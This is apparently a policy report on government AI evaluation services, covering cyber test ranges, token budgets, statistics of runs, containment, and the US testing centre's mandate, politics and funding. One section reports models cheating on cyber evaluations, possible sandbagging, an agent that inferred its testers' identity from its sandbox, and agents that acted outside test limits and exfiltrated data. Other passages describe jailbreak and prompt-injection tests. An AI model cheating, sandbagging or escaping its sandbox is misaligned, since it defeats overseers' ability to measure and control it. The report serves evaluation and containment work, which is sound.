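One measure of this improvement is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On the institute's narrower hacking puzzles, the horizon for 80 per cent success has doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(5/4.7), or about 2.1, during five months of construction. For a range to stay difficult for a further year, it has to allow for 17 months of progress, a factor of 2^(17/4.7), or about 12. Its designers would have to aim at tasks about twelve times as long as today's models can complete,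 and they would have no model capable enough to test whether the range works as intended.

One range probably can't do that. A service could instead start building new ranges at regular intervals and accept that each will be useful only briefly. If a range takes five months to build and stays useful for three, the service needs an average of 5/3, or about 1.7, under construction to keep one in use. It would have to pay two building teams continuously, or a contractor. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises dozens of ready-made scenarios as well as custom ones, so a government can buy some of this work. However, a developer may have bought the same ready-made scenarios to train or test its models.

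A range that the best models always beat still has some uses. Zero Energy can no longer rank the two Astra models by success, but it shows that the newer one finished in about a third of the time and at about 40 per cent of the cost. The Last Ones still separates weaker models. The Decoder reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on it, and that open models trailed the closed leaders by about seven months. Such measurements matter to a government that wants to know when a dangerous skill will be freely downloadable.

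Correcting the setup error will also create work. The next version of Zero Energy will test two starting points separately, one outside the network and one with a foothold. Its scores won't be directly comparable with those from November, so the institute would have to run both Astra models again on the new version to link the two sets. At median costs, twelve runs of each model would cost about $2,000 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $5,100 for GPT-6 Astra. That is far less than the cost of five months of specialists' time, but the institute would again need OpenAI to provide the same versions with the safeguards off. An access agreement for a routine service should therefore cover retests as well as the first test.

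### Why a cheap test can mislead

Models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and testers usually cap how many an agent may use on each task. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that low caps hide some of what recent models can do. In July, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the finding to software engineering and mathematics. The institute's researchers raised the cap in stages and measured the score at each one, which gave them a curve for each model instead of a single number.

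About 8 per cent of the narrower hacking puzzles took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and a few took 50 million. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14.

A low token cap affects long tasks most. The number of tokens an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap stops the agent partway through the longest tasks, which are often the ones a government most wants to know about, and these unfinished attempts count as failures.

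No model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. The Decoder puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so at the same rate a 10-million-token run would cost $8.50. A testing office that chose the smaller budget would have saved about $77 per run, but it would have recorded no takeovers by any model, including Mythos Preview, and an official who took that as reassurance would have been badly wrong.

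Low token caps also make progress look slower than it is, because newer models make better use of a large budget than older ones do. For models released in the year to July, the institute estimated a rate of progress about 60 per cent higher with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million.

More inference compute does not always raise scores. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The gains seem largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested up to 12 models on seven sets of tasks and warn that a low score under a single restrictive budget may reflect the setup more than the model. METR (2026) sensibly suggests that a raw score is enough when extra compute barely changes it, and that otherwise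 the measure has to account for compute.

The institute now tests at several token budgets and is trying to define a "minimum informative budget", the point beyond which more tokens no longer help a model solve harder tasks. For the strongest models, that budget may be more than a public body can afford. In that case, the report should give the score as a lower bound and state the budget at which testing stopped.

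A service can't afford to test every release at a full set of token budgets. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as 5 runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. If every run used its whole allowance, that would be 26.75 billion tokens, or about $23,000 at the Opus rate. But the paper found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The short runs were poor predictors of which new tasks a new model could do. They could still help with the screening rule that UK AISI lacks, by showing which releases differ enough from their predecessors to need the full test.

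### How many runs are enough?

The newer version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version in 3 of 10. The success rate seems to have doubled, but ten attempts are too few to establish that.

A confidence interval shows how far the true success rate might lie from the observed one. The Wilson interval is a standard choice for small numbers of runs. If *p* is the observed share of successes, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, its two ends are:

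(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 6 successes in 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is 0.57 ± 0.26, or roughly 31 to 83 per cent. For 60 successes in 100 runs, it is roughly 50 to 69 per cent. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Model | Range | Full successes | 95% Wilson interval |
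|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 74–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 76–100% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones overlap a great deal. If the versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37 per cent of the time, given nine successes in their twenty combined runs (Fisher's exact test). The newer version may well be better, as its win on Cooling Tower suggests, but an official should not pay more for it on the basis of these ten runs.

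Precision is expensive because halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many runs. Going from 10 runs to 100 narrows the interval in the example from 52 percentage points to 19. On The Last Ones, at $85 a run, that increase raises the cost from $850 to $8,500. On Zero Energy, 100 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at the median cost would come to about $16,800.

Time is the harder constraint. A hundred runs of 15.4 hours each would take 64 days one after another. To finish in ten days of round-the-clock testing, an institute would need seven copies of the network running at once, or eighteen for the slower GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI did its twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, which required several copies running in parallel. A service must therefore be able to create identical networks on demand and check that they are identical, since a misconfiguration in the template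 would affect them all.

The right number of runs depends on the decision. One genuine success is enough to show that a model *can* take over a network. Showing that it almost never succeeds takes far more runs, because ten failures in ten runs are still consistent with a true success rate of up to 28 per cent. Lowering that limit below 5 per cent takes 73 runs without a single success. UK AISI's open-source tool optstop helps testers ration runs by continuing where uncertainty is high and stopping where the estimate is precise or stable enough.

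A thousand runs on Zero Energy would give a precise result, but only for that range. A department that wants to know about company networks in general would learn more from ten runs on each of ten different ranges than from a hundred runs on one, but this would require building nine more ranges.

### Cheating and test awareness

On 21 July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating means getting the score without doing the task as the testers intended, and it may inflate one model's score more than another's.

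Cheating is harder to define on a range with no planted route than in a puzzle with one intended solution, where any shortcut is suspect. On Zero Energy, testers hoped to see unexpected routes through the company's network, but an attack on the scoring software or the machines running the range would be cheating. Testers have to define in the written method where the simulated company ends and the test equipment begins. Reviewers then have to check every successful run against that boundary, because one false success in ten changes the result a lot. They should also record any cheating, since a model that attacks its own test may do something similar when deployed.

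Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and the test environment can give them clues. In April 2026 the institute's engineers placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on their own research platform to see what it could learn. Despite the engineers' initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

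The experiment shows that a sandbox can stop an agent's actions and still leak information to it, but not that models use such clues to change their scores. Still, Zero Energy has no real users, and a capable agent might notice that nobody at the company appears to be working. Simulated staff who send email and open files would make the range more convincing but also more expensive to build.

Test awareness does little to weaken the main result for Zero Energy. A model can't fake a break-in it is unable to carry out, so the Astra models' successes are valid if the transcripts show no cheating. The failures are less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol could have been sandbagging.

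### What containment a government site now needs

The skills a model needs to succeed on a test range could also help it escape. In 2026, agents at several organisations acted outside the limits of their tests, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July and the agents that took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's testing.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team saw unusual data transfers leaving the research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The response was quick, but the team noticed the incident only after traffic had already left the systems. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests.

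AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI made before it restarted testing: tighter controls on internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. AISI resumed most testing around 1 October, about two months after the incident, and said that some security work remained.

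On 12 November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that run such tests. It tells them to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, with credentials that expire quickly and are easy to cancel. It also warns against relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. This matters especially for capability tests, because testers often switch the safeguards off and the model may ignore an instruction to stay inside the test.

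The incidents and the guidance suggest a minimum standard for a government site. High-risk tests should have no live internet connection unless a named person approves one for a stated reason. The site should keep the test machines separate from the institute's other systems and remove details that would identify the institute or its staff. Someone has to watch each run live, with the authority to stop it without asking the researcher responsible for the test. The site should also regularly use the strongest models it has to attack its own barriers. UK AISI has started doing this. In March it published a test of whether agents can break out of containers, a lighter kind of sandbox than virtual machines, and in July it described using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its own platform.

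Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic. The institute had allowed access in July because a real attacker would have it, and a model without it may score lower. But Zero Energy ran with no internet access in November and still produced clear results, so testers can learn a lot offline. For tasks that need the web, they could simulate the sites an agent would use, which adds to the cost of each range.

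Containment also affects whether a service can meet its deadlines. A research team can stop its riskiest tests for two months and catch up later, but a service that must give officials a result within ten working days would need a second, separately secured site so that testing could continue if an incident shut down the other.

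## The US centre: technical skill without a secure institution

Washington has an advantage over London in testing AI because most of the leading developers are American companies subject to American law. The US centre also has able staff. In July 2026 its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that many people rank the centre's technical talent among the best in the capital. But the centre lost two directors between April and July 2026, and other offices made the decisions that its tests could have informed.

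### Names and mandate

The Biden administration created the centre as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned it into CAISI. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new version "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its full title.

The centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order of 29 September 2026 that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic still wrote "CAISI" that day, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Reuters was using "CAISSI" by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials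 to move to White House* (2026), so the change dates from the two weeks in between.

The centre's mandate barely changed when it was renamed. SSTI, a US nonprofit that follows science policy, printed a list of the centre's duties in 2025. The current list, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens in almost the same words, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is industry's main contact in government for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and outside testers, and leads unclassified tests of demonstrable risks such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It compares American models with those of adversaries, and checks the adversaries' models for backdoors, which are hidden triggers for malicious behaviour. It also writes guidelines with the rest of NIST, develops test methods with the defence, energy,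 homeland security and intelligence agencies, and represents the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

This mandate does not specify which models the centre must test, by when, or who must act on the results. It also makes one small office responsible for both examining American companies and defending them against foreign regulators. These jobs are usually compatible, but they would conflict if a foreign regulator cited one of the centre's findings.

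### Access by agreement

Like UK AISI, the centre cannot require developers to hand over a model. Under President Biden, leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* describes further work with two of them under Trump's AI Action Plan, which directed the centre to help protect companies from threats such as hackers.

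In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section on the centre's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation, but this doesn't show that the agreements had ended. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing frontier testing, and scores it published in July support their account. The centre had tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with some of their safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so both companies must have given the centre special access. But all three models were already in use outside the companies, so the scores are weak evidence about access before release.

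### The assessment of GLM-5.2

Those scores appear in an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released the model with open weights on 16 June 2026, so the centre could test it without anyone's permission. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and NIST (2026) published it on 17 July.

The testers downloaded the weights and ran them on cloud servers they controlled, rather than through Z.ai's service, which might have given different results. They used a compressed version that stores numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, since Z.ai seems to serve that version to its customers. A server fault could have made the model look weak, so they checked their setup by rerunning two public tests, and they reproduced the scores Z.ai had reported.

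The centre then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine tests of ability. Six of them show the pattern, with scores in per cent:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive | Solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
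| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix real bugs in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad science questions | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| OTIS-AIME | Solve advanced school mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics test can't separate these models because they all score near 100 per cent. GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, but 36 points below it on PortBench, which the centre built and keeps private. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the centre found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own uncontaminated software test.

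Answers to the public test may have leaked into GLM-5.2's training data, or PortBench may be harder and leave more room for models to differ. The scores alone are not enough to tell which. Either way, an official who relied on the public coding test would probably have overrated the model.

The centre put all the results on one scale using item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, so models can be compared even if they were tested on partly different tasks. On the centre's scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(*d*/400). If one model has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead would solve it about 76 per cent of the time, and a model 400 points ahead about 91 per cent.

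On that scale, GLM-5.2's general ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a compatible result on hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, four to seven months behind closed models, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This agreement makes the hacking finding much safer to rely on, although it isn't a strict reproduction.

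The safeguards gave mixed results. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. The centre also tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of 31 public attacks succeeded, although GLM-5.2 resisted attacks tailored to it less well than the American models did. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these tests show only how easily someone could misuse it through prompts.

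The centre's testing comes close to a routine service. The centre documented its setup, reported margins of error, and followed much the same process for the next model, GLM-5.3, publishing its assessment on 17 September, 34 days after the model's launch. Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3, and bypassed its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. Because they work for Anthropic, which sells a rival product, a government has good reason to run such tests itself.

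Speed is still a problem. The assessment of GLM-5.2 had been public for only four weeks when Z.ai launched its successor, GLM-5.3, on 14 August. Officials were also not required to act on the assessment.

### April to July 2026

While its staff did this work, the centre's position in the government weakened. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became its director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

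Testing seems to have continued without a settled director. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment four days before news of Fall's resignation. Two days after the news, it released a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

On 2 June, during Fall's tenure, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, it set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on security. The framework provides for government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Thirty days would have been enough to run a test like the one of GLM-5.2 and leave about a week for fixes. But 30 days is the maximum, so a developer that offered only three would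 also have complied.

The order gave the most sensitive testing to other bodies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking skills, and to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The NSA's director decides when to share the results with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). The centre's mandate covers only unclassified tests.

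#### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The order explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to let foreign nationals use them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, describes this as the first time the US had applied export controls directly to a model's weights. The department acted after reports that users could bypass the models' safeguards, which could have exposed the models' full hacking abilities.

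Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. On 26 June the department let about 100 trusted companies and agencies use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

The decision depended on how easily someone could get past the safeguards and what they could do afterwards. The centre exists to answer such questions, and it seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline. Yet Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, with little influence from the centre's tests. Transformer was arguing for a stronger centre and relied partly on anonymous sources, so it may have understated the centre's role. But no law required anyone to consider the test results, and the centre was part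 of the department that imposed the controls.

In the same period, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article calls the whole arrangement a licensing system in practice. If so, the government's unclassified testers had no fixed role in it.

### The halt to publication

In June the administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 9 June that the White House was reining in the centre. On 26 June Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let it publish as much as possible. He supported the NSA's new role, but argued that published findings help other researchers and that the centre's work on DeepSeek had helped American firms avoid unsafe Chinese models. In August members of Congress were asking about the halt, and on 8 November ABC News still described the centre as having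 stopped publishing its research.

NIST had resumed publication by 17 July, when it released the assessment of GLM-5.2, less than six weeks after the *Journal*'s report. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July, and the assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Since the change of name, the centre has also published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November it released NIST's draft guide *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is how much better a person does a task with a model's help than without it. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

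The news story is more accurate about American models. Every 2026 model assessment on NIST's list of the centre's publications is of a Chinese model. The comparison columns include some scores for American models, but not what the centre found when it examined those models in their own right. This pattern began before the June halt, since the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment came out in May. In 2024 the centre, then under its first name, published a pre-deployment test of an American model jointly with the British institute. The list shows no model assessment after GLM-5.3, so by 8 November more than seven weeks had passed without one.

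The centre has good reason to keep some results private, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to scores, which the centre already publishes for Chinese models. American agencies are also much more likely to be considering American models, so the centre publishes the least about the products most relevant to its own government.

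According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found but none that the US centre found. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have reported them privately. Outsiders can't tell which, so the comparison is weak evidence about the skill of its staff.

### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Congress gave the centre $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the year's funding at $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan that the centre receives over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government IT.

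The loan explains why published comparisons with Britain disagree. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, which is 8.6 times the $10 million from Congress and 5.7 times the $15 million total. ABC News left out the loan and put the US budget at about an eighth of the British one, while Transformer included it and put the British budget at almost six times the US one.

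Neither figure includes the £120 million that the British Treasury announced in October. If UK AISI spends that money over three to five years, its budget will be 12 to 14 times what Congress gives the US centre, or about 8 to 9 times the centre's total including the loan.

A two-year loan is also a poor basis for a permanent service. It can pay for computers or a new test, but a manager who uses it to hire evaluators doesn't know who will pay them in the third year.

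Recruiting is already hard. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House hearing in July that people with the right skills can easily earn more at private companies. He wants the centre to bring them in for limited periods, which he calls "tours of duty". This could attract better people than a permanent government salary would, but written methods are essential because these people will leave.

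### Closer to the White House

On 12 October, Reuters reported, citing The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report to it informally.

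Supporters of the change think it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The events of June support their view, because people close to the president made the important decisions about Anthropic's models, and the centre was not part of that group. Kratsios had also told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources".

Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's judgements on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Events in 2026 support the critics too. The White House removed one director, and the administration stopped the centre's reports. Cairncross's office also asked American developers in September to withhold new models from UK AISI.

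The two views are compatible, because a finding can reach the president sooner and still never reach the public. The greater problem for routine assurance is that the arrangement is informal. No public rule sets out who may change or withhold a finding, so an evaluator under pressure has nothing to appeal to.

The rest of the administration's system is just as opaque. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but the administration has not explained how it will check compliance. In early November it was refusing to release details of its framework for testing models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

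### The bills in Congress

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would put the centre into law. It would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST (House Science Committee, 2026). This would be the centre's fourth name and would bring back the initials CAISI. The bill would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority.

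A law establishing the centre would make it harder to abolish, and the added stability might help it recruit. Such a law alone would not have kept Burns in his job or the reports on the website in 2026. To prevent similar losses, Congress would also have to protect the director from dismissal and require publication.

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is more ambitious. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and move it out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. The centre would also license private organisations that audit AI models. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving the centre to the energy, defence or state department, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety.

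The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, is the only one of the three bills that would make testing before release compulsory. Developers of the most powerful models would have to give the NSA full access so that it could test whether the models help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. If this bill alone passed, American developers could no longer refuse a test, but the centre might be left with only foreign models and guidelines, and the NSA would probably classify much of what it found.

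None of these proposals is close to becoming law. H.R. 9363 has gone furthest, passing the House Science Committee unanimously on 25 June. The Great American AI Act was still an unintroduced draft in July and had lost the support of most Democrats because it would override state AI laws. Mills reported on 20 September that it had not reached a floor vote. Gottheimer's bill was introduced on 18 September. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

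Even a new law might not bring the centre much more money. H.R. 9363 would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would double the present appropriation, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. Obernolte offered amendments to raise the figure to $100 million and to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, then withdrew both. One obstacle was a House rule that stops a bill from exceeding the ceiling set by the committee that controls spending, in this case $20 million. Obernolte also conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required".

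## The cost of a fully equipped centre and the supply of evaluators

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published a detailed cost model for the US centre in 2026, after Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had caught much of the government unprepared. Nobody can know the exact cost, as Obernolte said, but IFP estimates that a limited version of the centre would need $26 million a year and an equipped one $84 million. In fiscal 2026 the centre had about $15 million, including its loan.

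The limited centre would test new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write basic standards and send a small team to international standards bodies. It would have little time for the intelligence agencies. The equipped centre would run more tests, more often, and carry out every task assigned to it in Trump's AI Action Plan. IFP wants a larger centre and took advice from testing organisations that might win contracts from one, so its estimate could be too high. But IFP published its method, so the figure is easy to check.

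### Rebuilding the $84 million

IFP divides the work into four streams. The amounts in this table are IFP's. The number of posts is this report's estimate, calculated by dividing each amount by IFP's full cost per person and assuming that the amounts cover only staff.

| Workstream | Cost per year | Posts (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Bring AI expertise into government | $3.5m | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6m | 70 |
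| Monitor the field and run evaluations | $13.7m | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards, work with industry | $10.2m | 29 |
| Total (derived) | $52.0m | 148 |

IFP bases its cost per person on a salary of $195,200, the top of the highest grade on the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8, roughly the ratio of NIST's internal running costs to its salaries, to get about $350,000. It then adds one support post for every six to ten specialists, and 10 per cent for other overheads. To that subtotal it adds 10 per cent for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing.

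With one support post for every six specialists, the derived total is:

$52.0m × (1 + 1/6) × 1.10 × 1.18 = $78.7m

With one support staff member for every ten specialists, the published parts add up to $74.2 million. They therefore fall between $5 million and $10 million short of the published total. A total of $84 million would leave $64.7 million for staff, or about 184 people. That means 36 support staff for 148 specialists, roughly one for every four and well outside IFP's range. IFP's article doesn't explain the difference, although IFP has put its spreadsheet online. IFP also writes in one place that the centre needs "at least" $84 million and in another that it would cost "up to" that amount.

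The multiplier of 1.8 already includes NIST's running costs, so the extra 10 per cent for overheads may count some of them twice. Without that 10 per cent, the higher of the two rebuilt totals drops to $71.6 million. But IFP acknowledges that the single salary it uses for all staff is too low for senior researchers and too high for administrators. An equipped centre would probably cost between $70 million and $85 million a year and employ 160 to 185 people. The same method gives a staff of about 57 for the limited centre, including 50 specialists.

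The pace of releases in autumn 2026 implies that about five models would be under test at any time. The equipped centre would have 39 people to run the tests, or seven or eight per model, although some of them would be studying foreign AI programmes instead. If the limited centre divided its staff in the same proportions, it would have 13 people for this work, or two or three per model, which is enough for an average week but not for three launches on one day.

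### Do tests last for years?

IFP expects the centre to need most of its 70 test builders at the start. Once built, the tests can run "for many years before needing major updates", and the builders can move on to other work, such as running the tests.

The experience of 2026 contradicts this for the hardest tests. Zero Energy was defeated on first use, so a service has to expect to keep building new ranges, and its builders never become available for other work. If the centre later wanted to double the 39 posts for monitoring and running tests, under IFP's plan it could transfer builders at no extra cost. If the builders have to keep building ranges, 39 new specialists would cost about $18 million a year, with overheads, contracts and computing in proportion.

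The assumption is more reasonable for the software around a test, since Inspect has outlasted several generations of models. A better plan would treat the software as a long-term investment and the tasks as a running cost. IFP's annual figure may be about right for the first few years, because it covers 70 builders. The mistake would appear later, when a finance office that had read IFP's cost model expected the building budget to shrink.

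### Is computing a small share of the cost?

Eight per cent of the subtotal is about $5.7 million of the $84 million. Whether that is enough depends mostly on how many models get a full test.

A full evaluation on one large set of 107 tasks costs about $23,000 at the Opus rate. The US centre used nine sets to measure GLM-5.2's abilities. If all nine were that large, each model would cost $207,000 to evaluate, and the $5.7 million computing budget would cover 27 models a year. Three developers that each release four models every seven weeks produce about 89 a year. The $207,000 estimate is pessimistic, because school mathematics problems cost far less to run than long hacking tasks. The short screening test of 20 capped runs would cost about $17 per model. The budget would therefore probably be enough to screen every release and fully test the important ones, but not to fully test them all.

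Those costs may rise. Models' time horizons have grown nearly sixfold in a year, and if testers lengthen their tasks at the same rate, each run would need roughly three and a half to six times as many tokens. Falling prices could offset some or all of the increase. The centre also needs computers to host open-weight models. MeriTalk reports that NIST has asked for information from vendors that can set up newly released models quickly and run them accurately without keeping the centre's data.

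Britain's spending suggests that IFP underestimates non-staff costs. Even if 100 of UK AISI's technical staff earned the institute's top advertised salary of £145,000, and each cost 1.8 times that, they would account for £26 million, or about 40 per cent of its £66 million budget. The rest must cover support staff, computing, grants and outside contracts. In IFP's model, 148 specialists account for 62 per cent of the budget. The comparison is rough, because the institute could have well over 100 technical staff and does some research that a testing service would not need. But a planner should expect to spend more than IFP's 18 per cent on contracts, grants and computing combined.

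### Where the money could come from

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for the centre in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The request includes a base of $11 million and $16 million for rapid testing of frontier systems, work on Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. It would cover IFP's limited centre with $1 million left over, but less than a third of the cost of the fully equipped one. The $20 million a year in H.R. 9363 would not cover even the limited version. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, told the July hearing that the real need would be "closer to $100 million a year", according to FedScoop. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported his amendment for that amount.

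Federal budgeting is slow compared with AI development. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) notes that the budget process begins a year and a half before the fiscal year. For fiscal 2027, it began in about April 2025, a year before Claude Mythos Preview. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026) was still a draft on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

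IFP lists several other sources of funding. NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 per cent of the $1.1 billion or so that pays for its laboratories' core work. Raising the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would take $69 million, or about 9 per cent of that flexible part. Using this money looks like the most practical way to pay permanent staff without waiting for Congress, but other NIST laboratories would lose it. The Commerce Department also has a fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, which would suit a new test network or a secure site better than salaries.

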